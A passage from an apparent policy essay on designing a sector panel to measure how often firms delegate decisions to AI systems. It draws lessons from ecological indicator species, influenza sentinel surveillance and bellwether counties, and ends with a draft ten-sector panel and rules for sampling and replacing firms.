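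The study did not test responses to individual model releases, but it did compare its payroll data with a national survey, the American Community Survey, by sector. From 2022 to 2024, the overall gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data and only 2 points in the survey, where it could have been due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, the most exposed group did worse by 7 points in the payroll data but better by about 25 points in the survey. Roughly half of that advantage disappears if the survey responses are left unweighted, and the Census Bureau had recently revised the weights. Still, a designer who relied on the payroll data alone could easily have concluded that the most exposed young workers were falling behind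 in hospitals and schools as they were in banks.

### Remote work, interest rates and education

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. One rival explanation is that rising American interest rates made firms cautious about hiring. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point difference between the most and least exposed fifths almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on office jobs.

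Remote work is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened substantially once they accounted for working from home. New graduates may be harder to train at a distance, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar decline in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and adjusting for remote work reduced the 18 points only to 15. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young workers' share of new hires.

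They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by role. Remote work alone seems unlikely to explain what happened to bank tellers, but it could explain part of the decline in other jobs.

Adjusting for education weakens the result more than adjusting for interest rates or remote work. The difference halves, from 18 to 9 points, after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, and adjusting for all three factors leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. The payroll data cannot show whether adjusting for education is right. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it hides a real effect. But the adjustment is right if the pandemic left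 recent graduates less well prepared, because education is then a separate cause.

The timing is also ambiguous because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in those occupations has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that 13 of those points only reversed the boom, while the other 17 took employment below its earlier relative level. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they call the patterns descriptive and say they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

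Even if AI caused the entire gap, the dashboard would be measuring employment, not delegation. Delegation can rise without job losses, and a company can also hire less without delegating anything. For example, a software company might stop hiring graduates because its senior engineers, helped by AI, write more code and still read every change. ADP's records are also anonymous, so the researchers cannot check which firms use AI. A delegation panel could, because its investigators would visit the firms.

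Using experienced workers as a placebo group creates another difficulty. A placebo group should be unaffected, but sentinels are useful only if the wider group is exposed to the same risk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge from textbooks while making knowledge from experience more valuable. If so, young workers could keep losing ground while older workers do not, and the young would not be sentinels for the whole workforce. The dashboard shows faint signs of the same pattern in workers up to 34, so it may still spread. The designers of a delegation panel would need to state in advance which sectors they expect to follow the sentinels and which they expect to stay unchanged, because no sector can serve as evidence for both.

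## What indicator species teach about inferring the whole from a part

The designers of a panel need some reason to expect that a sector will follow the sentinels before they can say that it will. Ecologists have faced the same problem for decades. A forest can hold hundreds of vertebrate species, too many to count, so managers watch a few and infer how the others are doing. *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species* (Landres, Verner and Thomas, 1988) defines an indicator species as one whose characteristics, such as its numbers or breeding success, serve as an index of something too difficult, inconvenient or expensive to measure.

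Ecologists use indicator species to detect pollution. Certain lichens disappear where the air contains too much sulphur dioxide, so their absence is a sign of the gas. Ecologists also use indicator species to follow the populations of other species, for instance by counting one woodpecker species to learn about every bird that nests in tree holes. The most ambitious use is to let a few species stand for a whole habitat. A 1981 proposal was to manage 414 species of forest vertebrates by looking after elk and three species of hawk.

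Lichens can indicate sulphur dioxide pollution because the gas acts on them directly. Elk numbers are evidence about salamanders in the same forest only if whatever changes one population also changes the other. Using a few sectors to stand for the whole economy is closer to using elk and hawks to stand for other forest species than to using lichens to detect pollution.

### The case against indicator species

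By the 1980s American regulations required each national forest to choose "management indicator species", and the Forest Service had to use changes in their numbers as a sign of how its work affected other species. Landres and his co-authors, two of whom worked for the Forest Service, concluded that the practice had little scientific support.

They thought the goals were too vague. They found no clear guidelines on when a manager needed an indicator, and they wanted every assessment to state how to tell whether it had met its aim.

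They also found that agencies mixed up their reasons for choosing a species. Some forests proposed elk as an indicator of habitat for other animals, although elk were on the list largely because hunters value them. Hunting also affects elk numbers, so a falling count may reflect hunting policy and not the state of the forest. One draft plan proposed the raccoon as an indicator of riverside habitat, but raccoons thrive on human rubbish and can live in many places. Federal guidelines let assessors rank species partly by how much habitat data already existed, which favours a well-studied species over a more sensitive one that few people have studied. A delegation panel could likewise include software engineering because it has unusually good records.

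A deeper problem is that there is little reason to expect species with different needs to respond alike. A guild is a group of species that use the same kind of resource. In 1981 W. D. Severinghaus proposed that a disturbance's effect on one member of a guild shows its effect on all the others. Landres and colleagues reply that the members may still differ in diet, breeding and habitat, and in what limits their numbers. Suppose a warbler and a flycatcher eat the same insects, but food limits the warblers while hawks limit the flycatchers. A good year for insects will then increase the number of warblers but not flycatchers.

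A comparison of managed and undisturbed old-growth forests in north-eastern Oregon covered 19 bird species in five guilds. In four of the guilds, the difference between the forests was not consistent across species, even in direction. Species in the fifth guild did respond alike, but there were only two of them, and two species will move in the same direction about half the time by chance. Dividing guilds more finely might make their members more alike, but each indicator would then cover fewer species.

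### An indicator as an estimator

Landres and colleagues recommend treating an indicator as a formal estimator, a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from data with a measured error. A manager who called elk a good indicator of salamanders would have to give the likely error of a salamander estimate based on elk counts.

The simplest such rule is a straight line,

T = a + bI + ε.

Here T is the target (salamanders), I is the indicator (elk), and ε is the part of T that the indicator doesn't predict. Researchers fit a and b using data from places or years with measurements of both. If the correlation between T and I is r, the spread of ε is √(1 − r²) times the spread of T. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the uncertainty about T by only 13 percent, and a correlation of 0.9 by 56 percent. Halving the uncertainty requires a correlation of about 0.87.

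Counting the indicator also introduces error. Verner calculated that detecting a 10 percent change in pileated woodpeckers from one year to the next, with 95 percent confidence, would cost more than a million dollars a year, so using the indicator would save no money. The values of a and b may also be wrong outside the place where researchers fitted them. Landres and colleagues cite several studies in which models linking animals to their habitat fitted poorly, and they want managers to recheck an indicator's response in each new area.

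### What the tests found

*Use of abundance of one species as a surrogate for abundance* (Cushman, McKelvey and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the abundance of one bird species could predict that of others. The data were 72,495 observations of 55 species on 1,046 plots in 30 sub-basins, the catchments of small rivers. The researchers analyzed both single plots and whole sub-basins, and grouped the species both by ecological reasoning beforehand and by patterns in the data. Few species were significant predictors at either scale or with either grouping, and those few explained little of the variation in the others.

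*Landscape-level patterns of avian diversity in the Oregon Coast Range* apparently describes the survey these plots came from, since the numbers match. The survey deliberately included landscapes with six different amounts of mature forest, so if the loss of old forest made most birds rise and fall together, the data had a good chance of showing it. But the test compared places, while a delegation panel would mostly track changes over time.

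Studies that follow sentinels over time report better results. Clark-Wolf, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *The capacity of sentinel species to detect changes in environmental conditions*, gathered 372 cases from 206 studies. The average correlation between a sentinel and what it was meant to reveal was 0.47. The average was 0.52 for yearly measurements and 0.38 for comparisons across places, though long-term trends may have inflated the yearly figure.

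By the formula above, a correlation of 0.47 removes about 12 percent of the uncertainty, and even this average is inflated. When a study reported several similar measures, Clark-Wolf and colleagues kept the strongest to represent the best case. They also ignored the sign of each correlation, so chance results could not cancel out. With ten yearly observations, ignoring signs would give an animal with no connection to its surroundings an average correlation of about 0.27. Keeping the strongest of three independent measures would raise that to about 0.44. The 0.47 is probably not all chance, because many studies have more data and several measures of one animal are rarely independent. But a new sentinel will probably still have a correlation below 0.47.

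Researchers tend to think well of the sentinels they choose. They described their sentinel as effective in 79 percent of the studies, and more than half of those who found a correlation below 0.5 did so too. This is a good reason to have outsiders evaluate a delegation panel.

Ecologists often rely on precedent when they choose an indicator species. Ochs, Lau and colleagues (2016), in *How do ecologists select and use indicator species to monitor ecological change*, reviewed 14 years of the journal *Ecological Indicators* and found 817 papers that used living organisms as indicators. The most common basis for the choice was earlier research, at 40 percent, and 17 percent of the papers gave no clear justification. Citing an earlier study helps only if that study tested the species under similar conditions. Nearly all the papers used statistics to assess how the indicator performed, which suggests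 that the problem is what people test rather than a lack of testing. *Selecting indicator species for biodiversity management* (2018), another review, found that only 21 percent of studies explicitly considered what managers were trying to achieve and what actions they could take.

### Where indicators have worked

Indicator species have a better record with pollution. Landres and colleagues accept this use because researchers have mostly established how the pollutant affects the organism. They still advise caution, since the amount of metal in an animal's body can depend on how the metal moves through the food web as well as on how much is in the environment.

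Biologists have judged streams by their plants and animals for more than a century. Niemi and McDonald (2004) mention a system from 1908 that used plants to classify zones of decomposition in a stream. Biologists also use the community of small invertebrates on the stream bed. Sewage uses up oxygen as it decays, so animals that need a lot of oxygen disappear and those that tolerate less remain. A flood could explain one missing kind of mayfly, but if ten kinds of oxygen-hungry insect are missing and worms have multiplied, pollution is a much more likely explanation.

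Predators can reveal changes in their prey. Researchers have combined data on the diet, breeding and numbers of penguins, fur seals and albatrosses into indices of Antarctic krill, the small crustaceans these animals eat. In San Francisco Bay, a plan for the herring fishery used data on herring's predators and those predators' other prey to suggest changes to catch limits. *Marine top predators as climate and ecosystem sentinels* (2019) adds that such animals can cross ocean basins, so they can reflect conditions over a large area.

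The figures from Clark-Wolf and colleagues give some support to relying on a direct link between the sentinel and the species it is meant to reveal. The average correlation was 0.51 when one preyed on the other and 0.39 when the two only lived in the same place. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage is uncertain, and a correlation of 0.51 is still modest.

In all these cases, people know how the change affects the indicator. The claims are also narrow: missing lichens are used as evidence about sulphur dioxide, not about the number of owls. The stream and krill indices also combine several species, so a problem that affects only one species distorts them less. The drawback is that very different situations can produce the same index value. A delegation panel with an average of 30 percent might consist of sectors that are all near 30 percent, or of half at 60 percent and half at zero.

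A sentinel that works may still give no early warning. In *Ecosystem Sentinels as Early-Warning Indicators in the Anthropocene*, Hazen, Savoca and colleagues (2024) distinguish leading sentinels, which respond before the rest of the ecosystem, from elucidating sentinels, which reveal something that nobody has measured. Penguins that go hungry because krill are already scarce are elucidating sentinels.

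### Measuring the target directly

Instead of using an indicator, one can measure what matters directly and accept that some of it will go unmeasured. A manager worried about a rare owl, for example, can count the owls. This works only if the manager has picked the right thing to measure and can measure it accurately. An indicator must meet the same two conditions, and using one also requires evidence of why it is linked to the target and where and when the link holds.

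Landres and colleagues would generally use indicators only when direct measurement is impossible, and they suspect that even for pollution, instruments are often cheaper and more accurate. Coal mines replaced canaries with electronic detectors in 1986. Wenger (2008) would let one species stand in for another only if managers urgently need to act and researchers either can't measure the target's response directly or have very little data on it.

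Caro et al. (2005) doubt that a substitute species can usually be used to predict how an endangered one will respond to disturbance. The substitution works only if disturbance affects births and deaths in both populations in corresponding ways, which they think is probably uncommon.

Similarly, a government that mainly worries about AI systems deciding who gets medical treatment or a prison sentence should audit hospitals and courts, because inferring their delegation rates from those of banks would add avoidable error. A panel makes more sense for the many other sectors that nobody can afford to audit regularly.

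### From species to sectors

Sectors that buy the same AI models resemble a guild, a group of species that use the same resource, and the members of either group can respond differently to the same change. Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess claims, and a hospital uses the same model to recommend which patients can go home. The insurer's managers decide whether a claims handler checks each answer, so they could drop that check within a week. In the hospital, a doctor has the authority to refuse the recommendation and may be liable for a bad discharge, so managers can't easily remove the doctor from the decision. A better model might raise the insurer's delegation rate from 20 to 60 percent and leave the hospital's at zero, even though both use the model equally.

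Investigators could therefore record what currently limits delegation in each sector. Delegation seems more likely to change in similar ways across sectors with the same limit than across sectors with the same supplier. For example, delegation in insurance claims might be a reasonable guide to delegation in small loans if accuracy limits both.

The limit can also change. Suppose two sectors delegate more each year as models become more accurate, until the only decisions left in one sector are those the law requires a person to make. That sector's delegation rate then stops rising while the other's continues to rise. A line relating the two rates, fitted to the earlier years, would match those years closely but give wrong predictions afterward.

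Some sectors might move in opposite directions. Researchers treat the breeding success of kittiwakes, a kind of gull, as a sign that pink salmon are scarce, because the two species compete for resources. Similarly, if banks hired most of the engineers who can install AI systems safely, delegation might slow in hospitals while it sped up in banks.

These examples suggest keeping claims narrow. A panel of insurers, lenders and online shops might support an estimate of how often firms delegate small financial decisions to AI. An estimate for the whole economy would need much more evidence.

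### Predicting a sector left out of the fit

That evidence would have to include successful predictions for sectors that weren't used to fit the model. Auditors would measure delegation directly in the panel and in several other sectors. Analysts would set aside one of those other sectors, fit the relationship using the rest, and compare the predicted delegation rate for the sector they set aside with the audited rate. They would repeat this for each sector outside the panel. Nobody has done this for AI delegation, because the audits don't exist.

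In this invented example, the delegation rate in the panel rises by 20 points in a year. The analysts assume that the rate in every other sector rises by the same fixed fraction of that amount. They set aside one of these four sectors and estimate the fraction from the remaining three. When they set aside hospitals, the other three have risen by an average of 11 points, so they predict a rise of 11 points for hospitals.

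| Sector left out | Actual rise (points) | Predicted rise | Error | Error if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 12 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 12 |
| Insurance | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Warehousing | 11 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Hospitals | 1 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 1 |

A common way to score such predictions is

Q = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors of a simple benchmark).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and a set no better than the benchmark scores 0. With "no change" as the benchmark, Q is a fairly good 0.63 here, even though the prediction for hospitals is ten times further off than a prediction of no change. In the earlier invented economy, health care had 80 percent of the weight when decisions were weighted by their consequences, so this one failure could ruin the estimate for the whole. The analysts should publish the error for each sector as well as the total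 score.

The example also gives the panel too much credit, because with a single year of data the prediction is just the average rise in the other three sectors, whatever happened in the panel. Testing the panel takes several years in which its delegation rate rises by different amounts. Suppose it rises by 5, 20 and 10 points. If retail rises by 3, 11 and 6 points in the same years, the panel is a useful guide to retail. If retail rises by 7, 6 and 7 points, a forecast of steady growth is more accurate and the panel adds nothing. The panel should therefore be compared with the best simple forecast analysts could make without it.

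Leaving out insurance but keeping banking can make the test too easy, because the two have similar rules and suppliers. A good prediction for insurance may then not carry over to hospitals, so analysts should leave out closely related sectors together. If they chose the sentinels because their rates moved with those of other sectors, they also have to repeat that choice each time without the omitted sectors, or data from those sectors will already have influenced the prediction. Twenty sectors form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about ten pairs would look related by chance even if none were.

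How well a surrogate represents other species can be scored on a continuous scale instead of as a pass or fail. In *Clustering and ensembling approaches to support surrogate-based species management*, Sofaer, Flather and colleagues (2019) combined several estimates of how strongly wetland birds are linked to the waterfowl that managers look after into a continuous score. Among the other birds, the sora, the American avocet and the black tern had the strongest expected links. A delegation panel could have a similar list showing how well it predicts each sector.

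The test is expensive because auditors have to measure the other sectors for several years before anyone can rely on the panel instead. After that, the panel saves money only while the relationships last, so auditors would have to recheck them from time to time. Where the panel predicts a sector no better than the benchmark does, as with the hospitals, auditors would need to audit that sector directly to estimate the whole economy.

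## Choosing the sectors and the firms within them

The designers of a delegation panel would have to choose its first members before anyone has measured delegation across the economy. Countries setting up flu networks often start with little data too, and WHO's standards include advice on choosing clinics and hospitals.

WHO puts feasibility and representativeness first when choosing sentinel sites. A feasible site has willing managers and staff, a dependable way to store and send samples, and stable long-term funding. A representative site treats a cross-section of the public, so a general hospital is usually better than a specialist one. A country that wants to estimate how many people fall ill also needs to know each site's catchment, the population that would go there for treatment. WHO gives no ideal number of sites and recommends starting with one or a few.

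A firm's catchment would be its share of the sector's decisions. If a lender in the panel decides 50,000 of the country's 2 million small loans a year, its catchment is 2.5 percent.

### How Indonesia chose six hospitals

Indonesia used an earlier version of these criteria for a network that started in 2013. *Application of WHO's guideline for the selection of sentinel sites* (Susilarini, Sitorus and colleagues, 2014) describes how officials narrowed 2,165 hospitals down to six.

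The officials began with the 50 public hospitals that had taken part in two older surveillance systems and dropped those with poor records of complete and timely reporting, which left 20. They then kept the hospitals with the best reporting in each part of the country, which left eight. Teams spent four to six hours at each, checking staff, refrigerators, internet access and patient records. All eight could do the work, but the managers of two were unwilling, so the officials chose the other six. They could also afford only six, since each site cost about $40,000 a year and they wanted funding for three years.

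Some Indonesian decision-makers favoured a site in every province. Susilarini and colleagues argue that sites in neighbouring provinces with similar populations would add cases and laboratory costs but little new information about how flu differs between regions.

Officials excluded 99 percent of the hospitals before they considered geography, so they could only look for a representative group among hospitals with surveillance experience. This was sensible for a country whose older systems had suffered from inactive sites. But starting a delegation panel with firms that keep complete decision logs could bias its delegation rate. The rate would be too low if those firms are unusually careful about review, or too high if they have good logs because software already makes most of their decisions.

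### The trouble with volunteers

Most flu networks depend on volunteers, who may differ from everyone else. *Incidence estimation from sentinel surveillance data* found that Belgium's sentinel laboratories had larger market shares than other laboratories and were more often in the densely populated north. *The representativeness of a European multi-center network for influenza-like-illness participatory surveillance* compared 25,481 people who reported their health online with the populations of their seven countries, and found that the youngest and oldest were underrepresented among the participants.

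People may also volunteer because of what investigators want to measure. In England, participants in an online flu survey reported more illness in their first questionnaire than in later ones, which suggests that falling ill had prompted some to join. *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour* notes that newcomers could also report illnesses from many weeks earlier, which is another possible explanation for the difference. A firm might similarly join a delegation panel because it had just installed an AI system and wanted to show that its staff supervise it well.

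Gaps in coverage can make data least useful where the need is greatest. *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* reports that a combination of clinic reports, internet searches and emergency-room records predicted the next week's flu hospitalisations less reliably in poorer populations. Flu rose and fell more uniformly across poor neighbourhoods, which should have made it easier to predict. The predictions were probably worse because the data missed many poor people or misrepresented them.

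Volunteers also stop reporting. Texas had 205 providers in its flu network in the winter of 2009–10, but only about half reported in most weeks, according to *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012).

France's network of volunteer general practitioners had about 1,260 members in 2008, and *A survey of primary care physician practices in antibiotic prescribing* describes them as representative of French practitioners in age, location and type of practice. A panel of volunteer firms could likewise match the economy in size and region, but this wouldn't show that they review AI decisions as often as other firms do. It would be better to draw firms at random and, if possible, require them by law to take part.

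### Choosing sites by coverage

Researchers have tried to improve on volunteer networks by calculating where the sites should be. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level*, looked for the sites in Iowa that would cover the most people within a 20-mile radius. The best single site covered 15 percent of the population, and a second raised this to 25 percent. Iowa's 22 volunteer sites covered 56 percent. Ten well-chosen sites could have covered as much, and 22 could have covered more than 75 percent.

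Covering more people doesn't necessarily improve every kind of estimate. In *How many suffice?*, Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013) used two million billing records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to simulate which cases Iowa's network would detect. The state's 19 sites in 2007 would have detected 24.2 percent of cases. Nineteen sites chosen for coverage would have detected 28.5 percent, and 19 chosen at random would have detected 13.7 percent on average.

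The choice of sites mattered much less for tracking the timing of the epidemic. The correlation between detected and actual cases over time was 0.98 for the state's sites, 0.99 for the calculated ones and 0.97 for the random ones. Two well-placed sites were enough for a correlation of 0.9, or six when Fairchild and colleagues counted only diagnoses of influenza itself. Flu has a large peak every winter, so cases at even a badly placed site can rise and fall with the epidemic. Delegation has no known seasonal cycle, so a panel might need more sites to distinguish a real acceleration from noise.

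The coverage method needs only population figures, so designers could use a similar method from the start. They would list the kinds of decision they care about, estimate how many each sector makes, and choose the sectors with the most. But this would favour sectors that make many trivial decisions, and it would ignore whether two sectors provide the same information.

### Choosing sites by what they add

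Scarpino and colleagues' method for Texas takes this overlap into account. They wanted a network whose reports would predict flu-related hospitalisations across the state, so they used past data to simulate the reports of one provider in every postal area. Their algorithm is called greedy because it makes the best available choice at each step and never reconsiders:

1. Start with no sites.
2. Try adding each candidate in turn, and calculate how much of the variation in hospitalisations the enlarged network would explain.
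3. Keep the candidate that gives the highest figure.
4. Repeat until the network is large enough.

A site that predicts well alone may add little to the others. In this invented example, each figure is the share of the variation in the economy's delegation rate that the sectors explain:

| Sectors in the panel | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Lending | 60% |
| Insurance | 55% |
| Construction | 30% |
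| Lending and insurance | 63% |
| Lending and construction | 80% |

The algorithm chooses lending and then construction, even though insurance is a much better predictor than construction when each is used alone.

In Texas, the chosen sites predicted hospitalisations better than sites picked for coverage, for population density or at random. Only two of the first ten were in major population centres. Flu rises and falls at about the same time in the big cities, so a site in San Antonio also gives information about Austin and Dallas, and rural sites add more. Scarpino and colleagues let the algorithm use Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from internet searches. The algorithm chose it first, then added sites outside the cities. A delegation panel could likewise treat the Census Bureau's adoption survey as a member that costs nothing extra, and look for firms that provide information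 the survey lacks.

Scarpino and colleagues tested the method by choosing sites with data from 2001 to 2007 and predicting hospitalisations in 2008. It did best at almost every network size, but the predictions stopped improving at around 100 sites because the model, with only 222 weeks of past data, had begun to fit chance patterns in those years. They also warn that a network designed for seasonal flu may be poor at detecting a new strain or tracking flu in a particular group.

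This algorithm can't choose the first delegation panel because it needs a history of the economy-wide rate. Even two years of quarterly audits would provide only eight readings, and a formula with seven sectors and a constant can fit any eight readings perfectly, whether or not the sectors predict anything. The algorithm would become useful only after many more readings, for deciding which sectors to add or drop.

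### Watching people's friends

Designers of an early-warning panel could look for members that change before the others. In an outbreak, people with many contacts tend to catch an infection early, but mapping everyone's contacts is rarely practical. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, avoided the mapping by asking randomly chosen people to name their friends and then watching the friends.

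This works because a popular person has more chances to be named. If people have an average of μ friends, and the variance of that number is σ², then the average number of friends that a friend has is

μ + σ²/μ.

If people have an average of 10 friends, with a variance of 50, their friends have an average of 15. If everyone has exactly 10, the variance is zero and friends are no better connected than anyone else.

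Christakis and Fowler followed 319 randomly chosen Harvard undergraduates and 425 of their friends during the flu outbreak of autumn 2009. Based on diagnoses by medical staff, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends, with a 95 percent interval from 9.9 to 16.6 days. Based on symptoms the students reported themselves, the lead was only 3.2 days. Students' own ratings of their popularity did not identify an early group. Both leads come from a single outbreak at one college, and they differ so much that it is hard to say how much warning the method would give elsewhere.

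To track delegation, investigators could ask a random sample of firms which other firms they look to when deciding how to use AI, and then watch the firms they name. This should give early warning if firms copy one another. If they all delegate because the same model became cheaper, these well-connected firms may not start any earlier than others. Christakis and Fowler suggest also watching a random group, because a gap between the two groups would be evidence that something is spreading from one member to another.

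### Why the best sentinels depend on the aim

*Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* (Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used simulated outbreaks to compare three ways of choosing sentinels: the people with the most contacts, people chosen at random, and random contacts of random people. The outbreaks spread through an artificial network, a network of Venezuelan engineering students who shared classes, and a network of people who used the same public wireless hotspots in Montreal.

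The best-connected people gave the earliest warning, but the lead time varied greatly. The table shows how many days earlier, on average, they reached 1 percent infection than the whole population did.

| Network | If each case initially infects three others | If each case initially infects five others |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan students | 2.5 days | 0.7 days |
| Artificial network | 27 days | 15.2 days |
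| Montreal hotspots | 35 days | 18.1 days |

When the disease spread faster, warning was shorter and people would also have less time to respond. Infection among the best-connected people was a very poor estimate of how common it was in the whole population. In Montreal, with each case infecting three others, infection among them peaked at an average of 29 times the peak in the whole population. Randomly chosen people gave a good estimate but not an early warning.

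The random contacts were a compromise in Montreal and the artificial network, where they gave some warning and followed the overall epidemic better than the best-connected people did. Among the students, who mostly had similar numbers of contacts, they did no better than random people. Herrera and colleagues still favour them when the network is unknown, because the results depend less on how fast the disease spreads. For delegation, separate groups for warning and for estimating the level seem better, because a single group chosen as a compromise could do both jobs badly.

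### Bellwether counties

Past accuracy can also be an unreliable guide to choosing sentinels. American journalists have long visited bellwether counties, which have a record of voting for the winner of the presidential election. Nineteen counties backed the winner in all ten elections from 1980 to 2016. Only one of them, Clallam County in Washington State, voted for Joe Biden when he won in 2020, and it voted for the losing candidate, Kamala Harris, in 2024.

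Luck probably produced part of the record. The United States has about 3,100 counties. If each had picked its candidate by tossing a coin, about three would have been right ten times in a row (3,100/2¹⁰). More than three were, because a county whose voters resemble the country's has a better chance than a coin. But a county can become less representative over time. Many of the 19 were whiter than the country and had a smaller share of college graduates, and those differences mattered more as American voters divided by education.

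A winning streak could also continue even when a county's voters were far from typical. Vigo County, Indiana, backed the winner of every presidential election from 1956 through 2016. But in 2016 it preferred Donald Trump by about 15 percentage points, while he narrowly lost the national popular vote.

A sector could keep a similar record by speeding up or slowing down whenever the economy did, even as its delegation rate moved further from the economy's. Designers should therefore compare the size of the changes as well as their direction, and have a reason to expect the match to continue. The greedy algorithm needs the same precautions because it also relies on past performance.

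### How many sectors is ten sectors?

Ten sectors can provide much less information than their number suggests. Suppose a panel's average is used to estimate the economy-wide delegation rate. If each sector's deviation from that rate is independent of the others, deviations above the rate tend to cancel those below it. Averaging removes much less of the error if the sectors tend to be too high or too low together.

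The effective number of sectors is the number of independent sectors that would give an equally precise average. If n is the number of sectors, and r is the correlation between any two sectors' deviations, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten sectors with r = 0.6 give about as much information as 10/6.4, or 1.6, independent ones. If a single sector typically deviates by 15 points, the average of ten independent sectors would typically be off by about 5 points, but with r = 0.6 it would be off by 12. Adding ten similar sectors would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.7 here. Choosing ten sectors with r = 0.1 instead would raise the effective number to 5.3.

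The correlation r is between the deviations, not the delegation rates. If the economy's rate rises by 10 points and every sector's rises with it, the deviations don't change, and the panel tracks the rise correctly. The problem is a cause that affects only the panel, such as a software supplier that serves most of its members.

The formula measures only random error. If designers choose ten sectors that delegate early, all ten will probably be above the economy-wide rate, and their average will be too high no matter how independent the sectors are of one another.

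The formula also helps decide how to divide firms among sectors. Suppose a panel has 300 firms, and the deviations of firms in the same sector have a correlation of 0.3, while those of firms in different sectors are independent. Thirty firms in one sector give about as much information as three independent firms. Ten sectors of 30 firms are equivalent to about 31 independent firms, and 30 sectors of ten firms to about 81. Using more sectors gives a better estimate for the economy, but the figures for individual sectors would be less precise with only ten firms in each.

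### A draft panel

This draft has ten sectors with about 30 firms or public bodies in each. The choices are based on judgement, because nobody has comparable delegation rates for these sectors.

| Group | Sector and decisions counted | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Software: merging code changes | Heavy use of AI agents, and automated tests that find many errors |
| Early | Online retail: approving refunds | Many small decisions, already in digital form and easy to reverse |
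| Early | Consumer lending: granting or refusing small loans | Digital records, but more regulation than software or retail |
| Typical | Wholesale trade: accepting orders on credit | Ordinary business decisions, with customers in many industries |
| Typical | Accounting: approving invoices for payment | Similar work in almost every sector |
| Typical | Manufacturing: buying materials | Office decisions in firms that mostly make physical goods |
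| Late | Construction: choosing subcontractors | Decisions that often depend on visits and personal knowledge |
| Late | Schools: placing pupils in classes | Few decisions, and parents who can object |
| High harm | Hospitals: discharging patients | A wrong decision can kill |
| High harm | Benefits offices: stopping payments | A wrong decision can leave a household without income |

The early group is meant to give advance warning. It includes three different sectors so that a change specific to software, such as better automated tests, isn't mistaken for a change in the whole economy. The typical group is meant to show whether delegation is spreading to ordinary business decisions. If delegation rises from 20 to 50 percent in lending and online retail but stays at 5 percent in wholesale and accounting, the early sectors may just be unusual.

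The sectors expected to adopt delegation late serve as a comparison, so designers would have to publish their expectations for each one beforehand. If delegation rises as fast in construction as in lending, either it is spreading more widely than the designers thought or they were wrong to classify construction as a late adopter.

The panel includes hospitals and benefits offices because people would want to know how often software discharges patients or stops payments without review, even if these sectors turn out to be poor guides to others. A sample of 30 benefits offices could still miss the first one to let AI stop payments, so the sample would supplement a duty to report such arrangements.

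The panel's unweighted average would have little meaning because the mix of groups is deliberate, and an estimate for the whole economy would require reweighting. WHO's advice to start small also applies. A pilot could cover one sector from each group (lending, accounting, construction and hospitals) and add the other six sectors if auditors can apply the case definition consistently.

### Large and small firms

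A simple random draw within each sector would usually miss the firms that make most of the decisions. Suppose a country has 1,000 consumer lenders, and the five largest decide 60 percent of all loans. A random sample of 30 lenders would have only a 14 percent chance of including any of the five. A better design includes all five, draws the other 25 at random from the remaining 995, and weights each group by its share of the decisions.

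The small firms still matter because they may delegate for different reasons. A large bank can have its own engineers and a compliance department. A small lender may buy standard software and leave its settings unchanged, so whether anyone reviews a refusal could depend on the supplier's default. Auditors should record each firm's main AI supplier. If 20 of the 25 small lenders use the same software, the group provides much less independent information than 25 firms normally would, although it may still reflect the market accurately.

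A lender that decides 12 loans a year provides almost no information about its delegation rate, and visiting it may cost nearly as much as visiting one that decides 10,000. The panel could exclude very small firms by setting a minimum number of decisions, provided it publishes the share of the sector this leaves out.

### When firms leave

Firms close, merge or lose interest, so the panel needs a rule for replacing them. If the panel replaced every firm each year, as the Census Bureau does with its survey sample, differences between the old and new firms would look like changes over time. If the correlation between firms' delegation rates in one year and the next is 0.8, following the same firms measures the average change as precisely as drawing a new sample five times as large each year.

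Flu research gives some support to keeping the same sites. *Deploying digital health data to optimize influenza surveillance* (Lee, Arab and Goldlust, 2018) simulates one network with the same locations every year and another with new ones each year, and reports that fixed locations gave robust estimates and predictions.

But a fixed panel slowly stops resembling the economy. It contains only firms that have survived, and it misses new ones, which may have built their procedures around AI from the beginning. One solution is to keep most firms for five years and replace a fifth of them each year, drawing the replacements at random from a register that includes recently founded firms. Designers could also draw up a reserve list at the start, so that when a small lender drops out, the next small lender on the list takes its place. This would prevent organisers from picking whichever firm is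 easiest to persuade.

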